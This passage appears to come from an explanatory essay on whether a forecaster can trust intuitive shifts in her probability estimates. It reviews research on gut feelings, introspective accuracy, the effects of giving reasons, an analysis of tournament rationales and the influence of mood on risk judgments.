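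The claim depends on how the researchers measured what players knew. According to *Emotion-based learning*, Bechara's group asked players to tell all they knew about what was going on in the game and how they felt about it. Tiago Maia and James McClelland thought these questions were too vague. In 2004 they asked players to rate each deck, give reasons for the rating, and estimate the deck's average result and how many losses to expect in ten cards. The answers showed that players knew quite early which decks were better, and those who chose well could generally say which ones they were.

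Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, questioned players after every ten cards while recording their skin responses. Choices improved once players had useful knowledge, and the skin responses did not distinguish good decks from bad ones beforehand. *Performance Under Stress* raises the reasonable objection that repeatedly asking people to assess the decks may make them think consciously about something they would otherwise have left to intuition.

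In a 2014 review of unconscious influences on decisions, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that a proper test of awareness has to be reliable and sensitive, ask about the information that drives the choice, and come immediately after the choice. They found that few studies met this standard and that the evidence for unconscious influences was much weaker than commonly believed.

This dispute matters less to the forecaster than it might seem, because both sides agree that the gamblers had learned which decks were good. They disagree about whether the gamblers could have said so. When the forecaster says "I can't say why", it may only mean that nobody has asked her a specific enough question. That was true of the neonatal nurses. Once they were asked the right questions, they could describe their cues, and other people could use them. Kahneman and Klein report that researchers confirmed the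 cues with nurses at a second hospital and created a course for new staff.

### Where intuition can develop

Kahneman and Klein adopt a definition from Herbert Simon, who wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back something from memory, and the memory supplies the answer. A small child recognises a dog this way without being able to say what makes it a dog. Their two conditions follow from this definition. The environment has to contain reliable cues, even if nobody can name them, and the person must have learned them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

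An environment can be regular enough for this kind of learning and still be uncertain. Poker players can't know the next card, but good bets win more often than bad ones, so players can learn to recognise them. Misleading feedback is a bigger problem. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the disease and made his hunches come true. Forecasters can face a milder version of this problem when colleagues react to a new estimate within minutes. A forecaster who learns from those reactions will get good at predicting what her colleagues think, rather than what will happen.

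Political forecasts a few months ahead meet the first condition at least in part, since superforecasters stayed accurate from year to year. The second condition is harder to meet. In the weather task, feedback comes within seconds, while the cards are still on the screen. A tournament forecaster may wait months for an outcome. By then she may have forgotten what struck her about the question, and her next question may be about a different country. Her intuition is probably best on the kinds of question that recur, such as whether an incumbent will win or a ceasefire will hold.

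Even then she may miss weak cues. Kahneman and Klein point out that simple statistical models do particularly well compared with people when cues are weak, because a weak cue takes many cases to detect and must be applied consistently to be useful. They also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors, but poor performance in experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists and intelligence analysts.

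Forecasts of a global catastrophe by 2100 fail the second condition completely, and may fail the first as well. Kahneman and Klein point out how much of history can depend on chance. If Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all happened to be girls, the last century would have taken another course, and nobody can say which one. A forecaster could still have learned something from smaller events, such as outbreaks that did or didn't spread, but can only guess whether the same cues apply to the largest disasters.

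Skill at one task can make people overconfident in their judgments on a similar one. Kahneman is particularly interested in professionals who are good at one task and then apply the same knowledge to another. An intelligence analyst may get plenty of feedback on her short-term judgments and deserve her confidence in them, but feedback on her long-term judgments is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A superforecaster with a hunch about 2100 is in much the same position.

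### How much a doctor's hunch is worth

Family doctors come much closer to meeting the conditions, because they see many sick children and often learn within days what was wrong. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) used records of 3,890 children whom doctors in Flanders had seen for an acute illness in 2004. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the doctor recorded whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness and, separately, whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even without being sure why.

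The interesting cases are the 3,369 children who did not seem seriously ill. Six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had had a gut feeling about two of those six, and about 44 of the other 3,363. The likelihood ratio, which is the medical name for the Bayes factor, is therefore

$$\frac{2/6}{44/3363}\approx 25.5$$

A factor of 25.5 is very strong evidence by the standards of this subject, and would raise a forecaster's probability from 5% to 57%. But serious infection was so rare that 44 of the 46 hunches were false alarms. A hunch raised the probability of serious infection from about 0.2% to 4%, which is more than enough to justify a second look at the child. The absence of a hunch lowered it only to about 0.1%.

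The estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only two correct hunches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. The doctors also referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, and the extra tests may have found infections that others missed.

Van den Bruel and colleagues could partly reconstruct what set off the feeling. The child's drowsiness, breathing, weight loss and history of convulsions all mattered. The parents' concern that this illness was unlike any the child had had before multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by 36. But together the recorded features accounted for only about a third of the variation in when doctors had the feeling. The rest may reflect tacit evidence or noise.

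Later studies of children found weaker effects. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied feverish children at an emergency department in Riga and found a likelihood ratio of 3.1 for clinicians' gut feeling, or 4.9 for that of certified paediatricians. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections at 244 general practices in England. After adjusting for the symptoms and signs the doctors had recorded, it found no strong evidence that a gut feeling predicted a worse course.

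The English result illustrates the risk of counting evidence twice. A doctor's unease may be a well-founded response to a child's pallor and fast breathing, yet add nothing to an estimate that already accounts for both. Similarly, if the forecaster's 5% estimate in January already accounted for the worrying things she reads about epidemics, she shouldn't change it again because of a feeling that comes from the same reading.

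Nobody seems to have done a meta-analysis of the results for children. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* (2020), on late hospital admissions, found only two studies of gut feeling, the Flemish one and another in which the feeling was not a significant predictor. A meta-analysis for cancer, *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020), pooled four studies and found that the odds of cancer were 4.2 times higher when a GP had recorded a gut feeling than when not (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 7.9). The results varied a lot between studies.

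That figure compares patients the doctors worried about with patients they didn't, so it is larger than the Bayes factor of the worry. The counts from the four studies give Bayes factors from 1.6 to 4.8. As with the children, worried doctors investigate more, so they may find cancers sooner than they otherwise would.

A hunch is worth less the more often a person has it when nothing is wrong. HealthDay's *Parental Worry IDs Most Cases of Severe Illness in Children and Teens* (2026) reports a Finnish study of 2,375 visits to a children's emergency department. Moderate or strong parental worry was present in 91% of the severe cases, but also in 82.5% of the others, which makes a Bayes factor of 1.1. Here is what each of these hunches would do to a credence of 5%, if it told a forecaster as much about her question as it tells a doctor about a patient:

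| Whose hunch | Bayes factor | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Flemish doctors, children who seemed not seriously ill (Van den Bruel and colleagues) | 25.5 | 57% |
| Hospital doctors, feverish children (Urbane and colleagues) | 3.1 | 14% |
| GPs, cancer, four studies (Friedemann Smith and colleagues) | 1.6 to 4.8 | 8% to 20% |
| Parents in an emergency department (HealthDay) | 1.1 | 5.5% |

When the forecaster moves from 5% to 10%, she treats her feeling as about as informative as a GP's suspicion of cancer. That is a lot of weight to give a feeling she has never been able to correct against outcomes. If she worries about catastrophe most of the time, the parents are a better comparison.

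Studies differ on whether experience makes doctors' gut feelings more accurate. When GPs with over 15 years' practice in one Dutch study referred patients on a gut feeling, 43% of those patients had cancer within three months, compared with 26% for less experienced GPs. In Flanders, senior doctors had fewer gut feelings than junior ones, and their feelings were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that the cues behind a feeling gradually become part of the doctor's conscious assessment. If so, a good forecaster should be able to explain more of her belief changes as she improves.

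### Tests on actual predictions

Two groups of experiments tested whether intuition improves predictions of public events. *Predicting Soccer Matches After Unconscious and Conscious Thought* (Dijksterhuis and colleagues, 2009) reports the first, in which 352 people predicted four Dutch league matches and another 116 predicted five World Cup matches. Some answered straight away. Others saw the fixtures, then either thought about them for two minutes or spent two minutes on a distracting memory task meant to leave the problem to the unconscious. Among people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about football, the distracted group predicted best.

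A reanalysis of the same data did not support the result. Dijksterhuis and colleagues had divided people into experts and non-experts at one point on a nine-point scale of self-rated expertise. The advantage disappeared when other researchers tried different dividing points, including the true median in the World Cup experiment. It was also not statistically significant when they used the whole scale instead of two groups. Knowing which group a person had been in did not improve a statistical prediction of their accuracy. Several teams have also failed to reproduce the more basic finding that people make better choices after unconscious thought.

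The second group of experiments is more directly about trusting a feeling. Pham, Lee and Stephen (2012), in *Feeling the Future*, report eight studies with nearly 1,300 participants of what they call the "emotional oracle effect". In six of them they first asked people to describe either two or ten occasions when trusting their feelings had been the right thing to do. Two is easy, so people conclude that their feelings are trustworthy, while people who struggle to think of ten conclude the opposite. In the other two studies, on *American Idol* and one of the weather forecasts, people made their prediction first and later rated how much they generally trusted their feelings when predicting things. The results were as follows:

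| Prediction | People | Correct, high trust in feelings | Correct, low trust in feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic nominee, 2008 | 229 | 71.9% | 63.9% |
| Box-office order of three films | 171 | 47.5% | 24.4% |
| Winner of *American Idol*, 2009 | 104 | 40.9% | 24.2% |
| Dow Jones index a week ahead | 135 | off by 480 points | off by 655 points |
| College football final (knowledgeable half only) | 306 | 56.9% | 46.8% |
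| Local weather in two days | 52 | 47.1% | 27.8% |
| Local weather in two days | 116 | 35.5% | 17.1% |
| Local weather in two days | 175 | 53.9% | 21.4% |

The high-trust group did better every time, but the 229 people predicting the nomination were all predicting a single outcome. Anything that happened to make them favour Barack Obama would have looked like foresight. Pham and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the nomination, and it also applies to the singing contest and the football final. With only two singers left in the contest, even the high-trust group did worse than a coin toss. The weather studies are a better test because the participants lived in many different places.

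The statistics are also fragile. In seven of the eight studies, the main p-value (how often chance alone would produce a result at least that strong) was between about 0.01 and 0.07. A real effect of this size, tested on enough people, should usually produce some much smaller values. The percentages in the smallest weather study correspond to 16 correct out of 34 and 5 out of 18. A standard test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.18. The paper reports one below 0.02, so Pham and colleagues may have used a different calculation. No independent team appears to have published a replication.

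If the effect is real, it has limits much like the ones Kahneman and Klein would expect. Trusting their feelings helped people predict the football final only if they knew a fair amount about college football. In the last weather study, it helped them predict the weather at home but not in Beijing or Melbourne. When Pham and colleagues asked about the weather at home in two weeks instead of two days, the high-trust group was right 30.8% of the time and the low-trust group 28.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

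## Whether stated reasons are the real ones and whether asking for them helps

If the forecaster asks herself why she moved from 5% to 10%, she will probably think of a reason. The neonatal nurses did, and their reasons were sound. But people can also give fluent, confident reasons that cannot be the real ones.

### Invented reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. After reviewing many similar experiments, Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. On this view, people explain a judgment by naming whatever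 cause seems plausible. They are often right, because plausible causes are often the real ones, but an outsider could have guessed just as well.

A card trick gives more direct evidence. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for the person's reasons. On three of the fifteen pairs, he used a hidden card to hand over the face the person had rejected. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the count included swaps they reported noticing only afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike.

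In the other cases, people usually explained a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the explanations of real choices. Some people mentioned features that only the wrong face had, so those can't have been their reasons. A few instead praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, and seem to have been reporting what they had really liked about the face they chose.

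Johansson and colleagues also found that people were unable to give a reason about equally often for swapped and real choices. So in this experiment, giving a reason was no sign that the choice was genuine. This doesn't show that people invent most of their explanations for ordinary choices too, a radical reading the researchers mention, because a true memory and an invention can sound the same. But if they do, a listener can't use confidence or detail to tell them apart.

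### What people report correctly

Many psychologists came to believe that people know little about how they choose. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested this with better methods than were available in the 1970s. Their participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes described in a table by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the weights that best fitted each person's choices and compared them with the reported weights.

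The correlation between how much people said each attribute mattered and how much it affected their choices averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding such people lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues described the first two studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the result. The average guess was 0.44, and senior faculty guessed 0.32.

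Morris and colleagues also tested whether outsiders could infer a person's weights as accurately as that person could report them. They showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them for accuracy. These observers did fairly well, but the choosers' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights for homes and five times as much for films. The choosers evidently knew something that the observers couldn't infer from the choices. The most likely explanation is introspection, though memories of earlier decisions may have helped.

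Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. It was related to how people had made their choices, how well the model fitted those choices and how well people understood the questions, but together these explained at most about a quarter of the variation. None of the personal characteristics measured, including questionnaire ratings of how well people thought they understood themselves, reliably predicted accuracy. So a forecaster can't take her feeling that she has good insight into her own reasoning as evidence that she does.

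A student thesis on food choices was much less encouraging. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods with nine attributes and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that appeared to influence their choices most, compared with the 11% expected from random picks. However, Morris and colleagues used 100 choices per person because their simulations showed that estimating one person's weights takes a large number. With only 27, some of the mismatch may come from errors in estimating what people relied on.

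The high correlations for homes are compatible with the stocking result. Morris and colleagues showed the nine attributes on the screen by name, told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and then asked about each attribute in turn. The stocking shoppers had no such list, and if they had written one, they probably wouldn't have included position. People can apparently report fairly well how heavily they weighed the things they meant to consider, but they seem much worse at noticing an influence they wouldn't have thought relevant.

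A forecaster most needs to rule out causes she would never have chosen to take into account. If she moved to 10% because she thought harder about engineered viruses, she has a decent chance of realising it. But she may also give the viruses as her reason when her estimate moved because of a gloomy month, overlooking the effect of her mood.

### What giving reasons does to a judgment

Even a sincere attempt to find reasons can change the judgment. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had ranked for a consumer magazine. The students' ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at about 0.55, compared with about 0.11 among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. In a follow-up, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons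 were less happy with their choice weeks later.

Wilson's explanation is that people write down whatever is easy to put into words, such as how lumpy the jam is, and then adjust their opinion to fit the list. The list will leave out any tacit knowledge they have.

Judging jam is very different from forecasting, and agreeing with experts isn't quite the same as being right. But Wilson and LaFleur found a similar effect in 1995 when people predicted their own behaviour. Analysing the reasons for acting one way or another made people's predictions less accurate and made them more confident in those predictions. This is a problem for a forecaster because she would notice the extra confidence but not the loss of accuracy.

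Halberstadt and Levine tried the same thing on real sporting events. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a book on predicting college tournaments, reports that they asked self-described basketball experts to predict the eight games in one round of the national championship, in 1995 and 1996. One group listed three reasons for each prediction, while the other relied on intuition and avoided analysis. The group that listed reasons got 65.2% of its predictions right, and the other group got 70.4%. Following the betting spreads would have given 78.1% correct predictions.

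A gap of 5.2 percentage points over eight games is less than half a game per person, and everyone in a given year predicted the same eight games. If the reasons that came easily to mind happened to favour a few teams that lost, that alone could produce the result. Langbehn concluded in a master's thesis that choosing between gut feeling and reasoned analysis is unlikely to make any difference to sports forecasts.

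There is better evidence that the wrong kind of detail makes predictions worse. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* reports 19 experiments with 10,895 people and 724 professional games. People who first predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting who would win. The experiments ruled out fatigue and overthinking as causes. Kwanho Suk and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1.9 billion bets. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better*, people who bet on the exact score were worse at predicting whether a team would win, lose or tie than people who bet on the overall result. Bettors choose which type of bet to make, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but Suk's team also found the effect in the laboratory.

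One explanation fits both these results and the basketball study. Halberstadt and Levine suggested that looking for reasons draws attention to specific facts and away from the base rate, meaning how often such teams win. A forecaster who wants reasons for a higher risk of catastrophe can easily find vivid ones in the week's news, but thinking about how rarely such disasters have happened would take more effort.

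Whether giving reasons does harm also seems to depend on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like some advertisements, a task that suits intuition, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon, which suits analysis. In other tasks, giving reasons may not affect accuracy. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports an experiment in which having to justify a judgment only made people less confident in it.

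Estimating the risk of a global catastrophe is much more like estimating the length of the Amazon than like judging an advertisement, because it involves collecting facts and combining them, often with some arithmetic. Giving reasons does the most damage when it disrupts a good intuition, and a forecaster has had no chance to train one on global catastrophes. So she probably has less to lose by looking for reasons than a basketball fan does. She may have more to lose on questions about elections or ceasefires, if she has predicted dozens of them and seen how they turned out.

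### Asking for a reason before a change

The reasons discussed so far were for judgments made from scratch. A forecaster who wants to change an existing estimate is more like a company planner with a sales forecast from a statistical model. Planners often override such forecasts without improving them. Goodwin (2000), in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*, tested three ways of discouraging unnecessary changes while still letting people adjust for special events that the model didn't account for.

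The first method made the statistical forecast the default, so people had to ask explicitly to change it. The second required them to record a reason for any change. The third asked for the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast. The first two methods led people to make better use of the statistical forecast and improved accuracy, while the third was less successful.

People who only had to ask also improved, although they didn't have to give a reason. Perhaps a small obstacle is enough to make people drop changes they don't much believe in, and the content of the reason matters less than having to stop and produce one. If so, the rule could help even when some of the recorded reasons are invented. The textbook chapter *Judgmental adjustments* recommends documenting and justifying changes for a similar reason, which is that it makes overriding the model harder.

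Conditions in Goodwin's experiment favoured such a rule in two ways. The model was reliable when nothing unusual was happening, so leaving its forecast alone was usually sensible. The good reasons for a change were also easy to state, because they were special events that people could see coming. But the forecaster's 5% is only her own earlier judgment, which may have been no better than her 10%, and any tacit evidence she has is by definition hard to state as a reason. The same rule would protect her January estimate whether or not it was right.

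### Rationales and accuracy in a forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project let its volunteers explain each forecast in writing, and they wrote 424,764 of these rationales. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used them to test whether the quality of people's written reasoning predicts their accuracy. They kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 rationales with a median length of 35 words.

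The researchers listed 60 patterns that might appear in a rationale, such as using past cases to estimate a probability or looking only for evidence on one side. They recorded in advance whether they expected each pattern to go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. A language model, GPT-4o, then read each question, forecast and rationale and scored every pattern 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it was present. The researchers dropped ten patterns that almost never appeared and combined the other 50 into a single score, using a regression that sets the weights of unhelpful patterns to zero. For each question, they calculated the score with weights that came only from other questions.

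To measure the accuracy of a single forecast, they compared its Brier score with that of the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the same question, so that nobody gained by choosing easy questions. To measure the accuracy of a forecaster with at least ten qualifying questions in a season, they averaged her performance relative to other people on the same questions.

The combined score correlated with accuracy at 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters. Older methods, which mostly count types of words, had correlations of 0.06 and 0.39. A correlation of 0.19 leaves more than 96% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, but a lot of that is luck, since even a perfectly judged forecast of 10% will look bad one time in ten. In a comparison across seasons, the score predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the forecaster's record from the previous season did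 (0.16 against 0.13), but the record better predicted a forecaster's accuracy over a whole season (0.70 against 0.55).

The score was better at identifying weak forecasts than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by this score. Forecasts in the lowest group had Brier scores 0.13 worse than the crowd's, on the 0-to-1 scale. In the third group the gap was only 0.04, and accuracy improved only a little from there to the top group. A bad rationale is therefore a useful reason to doubt a forecast, but a good rationale is not much more reason to trust one than an average rationale is.

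GPT-4o might have remembered how questions from 2011 to 2015 turned out, which could have influenced its scores. To check, the researchers applied the same weights to a separate study whose questions resolved in summer 2025, well after GPT-4o's training data ended. The correlations in that study were 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so memory can't explain much of the result.

### Rationales that appeal to intuition

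One of the 60 patterns, "Gut Based", comes close to the forecaster's "10% feels right". GPT-4o looked for rationales that relied on instinct or intuition without citing evidence, with phrases like "I feel" or "it seems to me". Karvetski and colleagues expected such rationales to go with worse forecasts, and Gut Based was among the patterns with the strongest negative correlations with the accuracy of single forecasts.

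But people who wrote this way also tended to be vague and to oversimplify. To separate these things, the researchers ran a regression with all 50 patterns and the length of the rationale. Each coefficient is the difference in accuracy that goes with one standard deviation more of a pattern when everything else stays the same. The two columns use different scales, so only figures within a column are comparable:

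| Pattern | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gut Based | −0.004 | +0.005 |
| Extreme Confidence (the outcome is nearly certain) | −0.024 | −0.019 |
| Confirmation Bias (evidence for one side only) | −0.011 | −0.022 |
| Simplification Bias | −0.005 | −0.043 |
| FOG Based (generalities without facts) | 0.000 | −0.040 |
| Forecast and Rationale Align (the number fits the words) | +0.025 | +0.054 |

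The coefficient for Gut Based is close to zero in both columns, and its sign differs between them. If two rationales are equally vague, one-sided and confident, their expected accuracy hardly depends on whether one also includes "I feel". Intuition seemed to harm accuracy mostly because it tended to appear alongside these other traits.

This is some comfort to the forecaster, but the figure is hard to interpret. The patterns overlap, since a rationale that cites no evidence will often count as both Gut Based and FOG Based, and a regression can't separate their effects very well. If relying on intuition makes people oversimplify, controlling for oversimplification hides part of the harm. An average near zero could also combine good hunches from people who have learned to recognise something with bad hunches from people who haven't. Karvetski and colleagues did not analyse these groups separately.

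Forecasters who admitted ignorance by complaining that a situation was too complex to predict were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.12. The researchers had expected them to be less accurate.

Good forecasters may write better rationales, so none of this establishes that better rationales cause better forecasts. The project trained a randomly chosen group of volunteers in probabilistic reasoning, and their rationales then contained more facts and statistics, but that doesn't show how much of any gain in accuracy came from those changes.

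The study also provides little direct evidence about forecasters who change their minds. It covers only the first rationale on each question, because later ones were often procedural and many just noted that time had passed. It also leaves out rationales under ten words, because so many were stock phrases. "Affirming prior forecast" alone appears more than 37,000 times in the archive. But this cutoff also excludes people who wrote only "just a feeling" or left the box empty, so the Gut Based forecasters in the data are those who wrote at least ten words. Forecasters who wrote at least ten qualifying rationales in a season did somewhat better than the average for everyone on the same questions, but they may just have been more committed.

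### What readers reward

In the tournament's last season, forecasters on a parallel platform used a checklist from the project's training to rate the usefulness of rationales from one to five. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each. The average rating correlated with the accuracy of the forecast at only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the language model's score. Average ratings correlated at 0.62 with the length of the rationale (measured as the square root of the word count), although forecasts with longer rationales were no more accurate. Raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was one of the best signs of a bad forecast.

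The comparison was somewhat unfair to the readers because they saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. They therefore couldn't judge whether the probability fit the rationale, which was the pattern with the largest positive weight. In the 2025 study, people rated how helpful a rationale was for updating their own forecasts, and their ratings did slightly better than the model's score on single forecasts, at 0.19 against 0.16. Readers can evidently pick up something useful, but length was the strongest predictor of their ratings, at 0.53.

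A forecaster could easily make the same mistake when reading her own notes. If she writes a page about why the risk has doubled, she may find it convincing in December even if she wrote all of it after she had changed her estimate.

### What a missing reason shows

When a forecaster can't find a reason for a shift in her belief, that is evidence about where the shift came from, and she can treat it like any other evidence. To weigh it, she can compare how often she would fail to find a reason if the shift came from real information with how often she would fail if it came from noise or mood.

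Suppose, for illustration, that she thinks the two sources equally likely before she looks for a reason, and that she would find one for 80% of the shifts that come from information and 60% of the others, because people are good at inventing reasons. If she finds none, the odds against information are 40 to 20, so its probability falls from one half to one third. If she finds one, the probability rises only to 57%. If the right forecast is 10% when she has information and 5% when she doesn't, she should forecast 6.7% without a reason and 7.9% with one.

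The difference is small because her stated reasons are unreliable evidence of what caused her shifts. If she invented reasons as freely as the people in the card trick, the 80% and the 60% would be equal and she would learn nothing from a missing reason. She would learn a lot from one if she rarely invented them. She would have to know how often she invents reasons, and the variation Morris and colleagues found between people suggests she shouldn't assume she is one of the accurate ones.

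A stated reason is also useful because the forecaster can check it, whether or not it caused the shift. If she thinks a report from March persuaded her, she can reread the report, and a colleague can point out that its main finding was already known in January. A good argument is useful even if she thought of it after the shift, provided that her 5% didn't already account for it. When she can't state a reason, she has nothing to check and has to rely on what she knows about her past shifts.

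She needs honest records for that. A form that requires a reason should accept "none found". Otherwise she will be tempted to write down a plausible reason, and six months later she will be unable to tell it from the real ones.

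## How mood changes probability estimates

The forecaster would probably overlook a bad month as a cause of her higher estimate, because nobody means to factor in their own mood when they estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Psychologists have proposed two ways in which low mood could have raised her estimate.

The first explanation is that people treat feelings as information. When a question is hard to answer by calculation, they ask themselves, without quite noticing, how they feel about it. If the forecaster is gloomy because of a family quarrel, she may mistake the gloom for alarm about engineered viruses. The second explanation is that a gloomy person may recall gloomy things more easily. In June the forecaster might have thought of the 1918 influenza and the Cuban missile crisis but not of the many outbreaks that fizzled out. She would then be reasoning from an unfair selection of real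 cases.

Both explanations concern incidental mood, a feeling whose cause has nothing to do with the question. Dread provoked by the risk itself is different because it can reflect evidence. *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) calls relying on instinctive reactions to a danger the "affect heuristic". For *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (2003), Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues asked 973 Americans in November 2001 for the probability of various misfortunes in the next 12 months. Living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center was related to people's estimates of terrorism but not to their estimates of routine risks such as other violent crime. Whatever these people felt, it affected their estimates of the risks to which their location was plausibly relevant.

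Incidental mood seems to be less selective. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky (1983) had people read a short newspaper-style report of a tragic event, such as a death from leukaemia, and then estimate how often various causes kill people. The reports raised estimates for all the causes. Similarity to the risk in the report made no difference, although Johnson and Tversky had expected similar risks to show the largest increases. A happy story lowered the estimates by a comparable amount. Memories of particular dangers don't easily explain these general shifts, since a story about leukaemia shouldn't bring many floods to mind.

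If a forecaster's estimates of burglary and house fires have risen along with her estimate of a global catastrophe, she should suspect that her mood raised them. This test is imperfect, because an alarming report about governments' competence could reasonably raise several of her estimates at once.

### Fear and anger

How a bad mood affects estimates of risk depends on the emotion. *Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) found that fearful people gave high estimates of risk and angry people gave low ones. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Lerner and Keltner attribute this to the view of the situation that each emotion involves. Anger goes with feeling certain about what has happened and able to do something about it, while fear goes with uncertainty and a lack of control.

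After the September 11 attacks, Jennifer Lerner's team tested this outside the laboratory. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) used the same national sample as Fischhoff. *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (ScienceNOW, 2003) reports that the team measured people's emotions some weeks after the attacks, then used writing tasks, news articles and images to make some people more fearful and others angrier. *Security Perception* (Schneier, 2008) quotes Lerner's explanation that pilot tests had identified some news clips that triggered fear and others that triggered anger.

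Fear led people to give higher estimates of risk and plan more precautions, and anger had the opposite effect. This held both for emotions people already had and for those the researchers induced. The induced emotions are better evidence, because people who were already afraid may have had good reason to be. Anger about the attacks also affected estimates of unrelated risks such as catching flu, which fits Johnson and Tversky's result.

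Men gave lower estimates of risk than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap. This doesn't tell us how many percentage points fear adds to a person's estimate. The estimates were high enough that emotion could have inflated them. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that people gave themselves a 20% chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year, and the average American a 48% chance. In a country of about 285 million, even 20% would have meant 57 million people.

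The effect of a bad month on the forecaster's estimate therefore depends on which emotion she felt. If she spent the month worrying about her health, her estimate may be too high. If she spent it furious with governments for abandoning an arms treaty, her anger may have lowered her estimate, in which case whatever raised it to 10% must have more than offset that effect.

Even the direction of a mood's effect can vary. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of such studies, describes an experiment in which people sat in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the unpleasant room rated their lives as a whole lower but their own housing higher, presumably because home looked good by comparison. Similarly, a forecaster who has just read a history of the Black Death might find modern risks mild.

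### Blaming the weather

If people misread their moods as information, telling them where the mood came from should help. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested this in two experiments published in 1983. The first, they recall in *Mood as Information* (2003), took place in a small, dark, soundproofed room built for research on monkeys. Students described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail, which put them in the corresponding mood, and then rated how satisfied they were with their lives. The researchers had told some of them that the room tended to make people depressed and tense, and others that it tended to make people elated.

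Writing about a sad event lowered students' satisfaction with their lives, but much less if they could attribute their bad mood to the room they were in. This is evidence that the students used their mood as information about their lives, rather than that the mood lowered their ratings by bringing sad memories to mind. The sad event was fresh in everyone's mind, so if memories had lowered the ratings, attributing the mood to the room shouldn't have helped.

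In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned students on sunny or rainy days, pretending to call from out of town. Students were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, unless the interviewer first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" In both experiments, pointing out a cause of people's moods changed the judgments only of those in bad moods. Schwarz and Clore suggest that people look harder for an explanation when they feel bad.

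The weather result suggests that a forecaster should consider what else might be affecting her mood before she writes down a number, but it has not held up well in later studies. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) compares it with a study of 90,000 answers to an Australian survey, in which the weather on the day had essentially no effect on life satisfaction. A study of a million Americans found no effect either, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. The original effect also seems too large for rain to have caused. It was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, which is more than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed.

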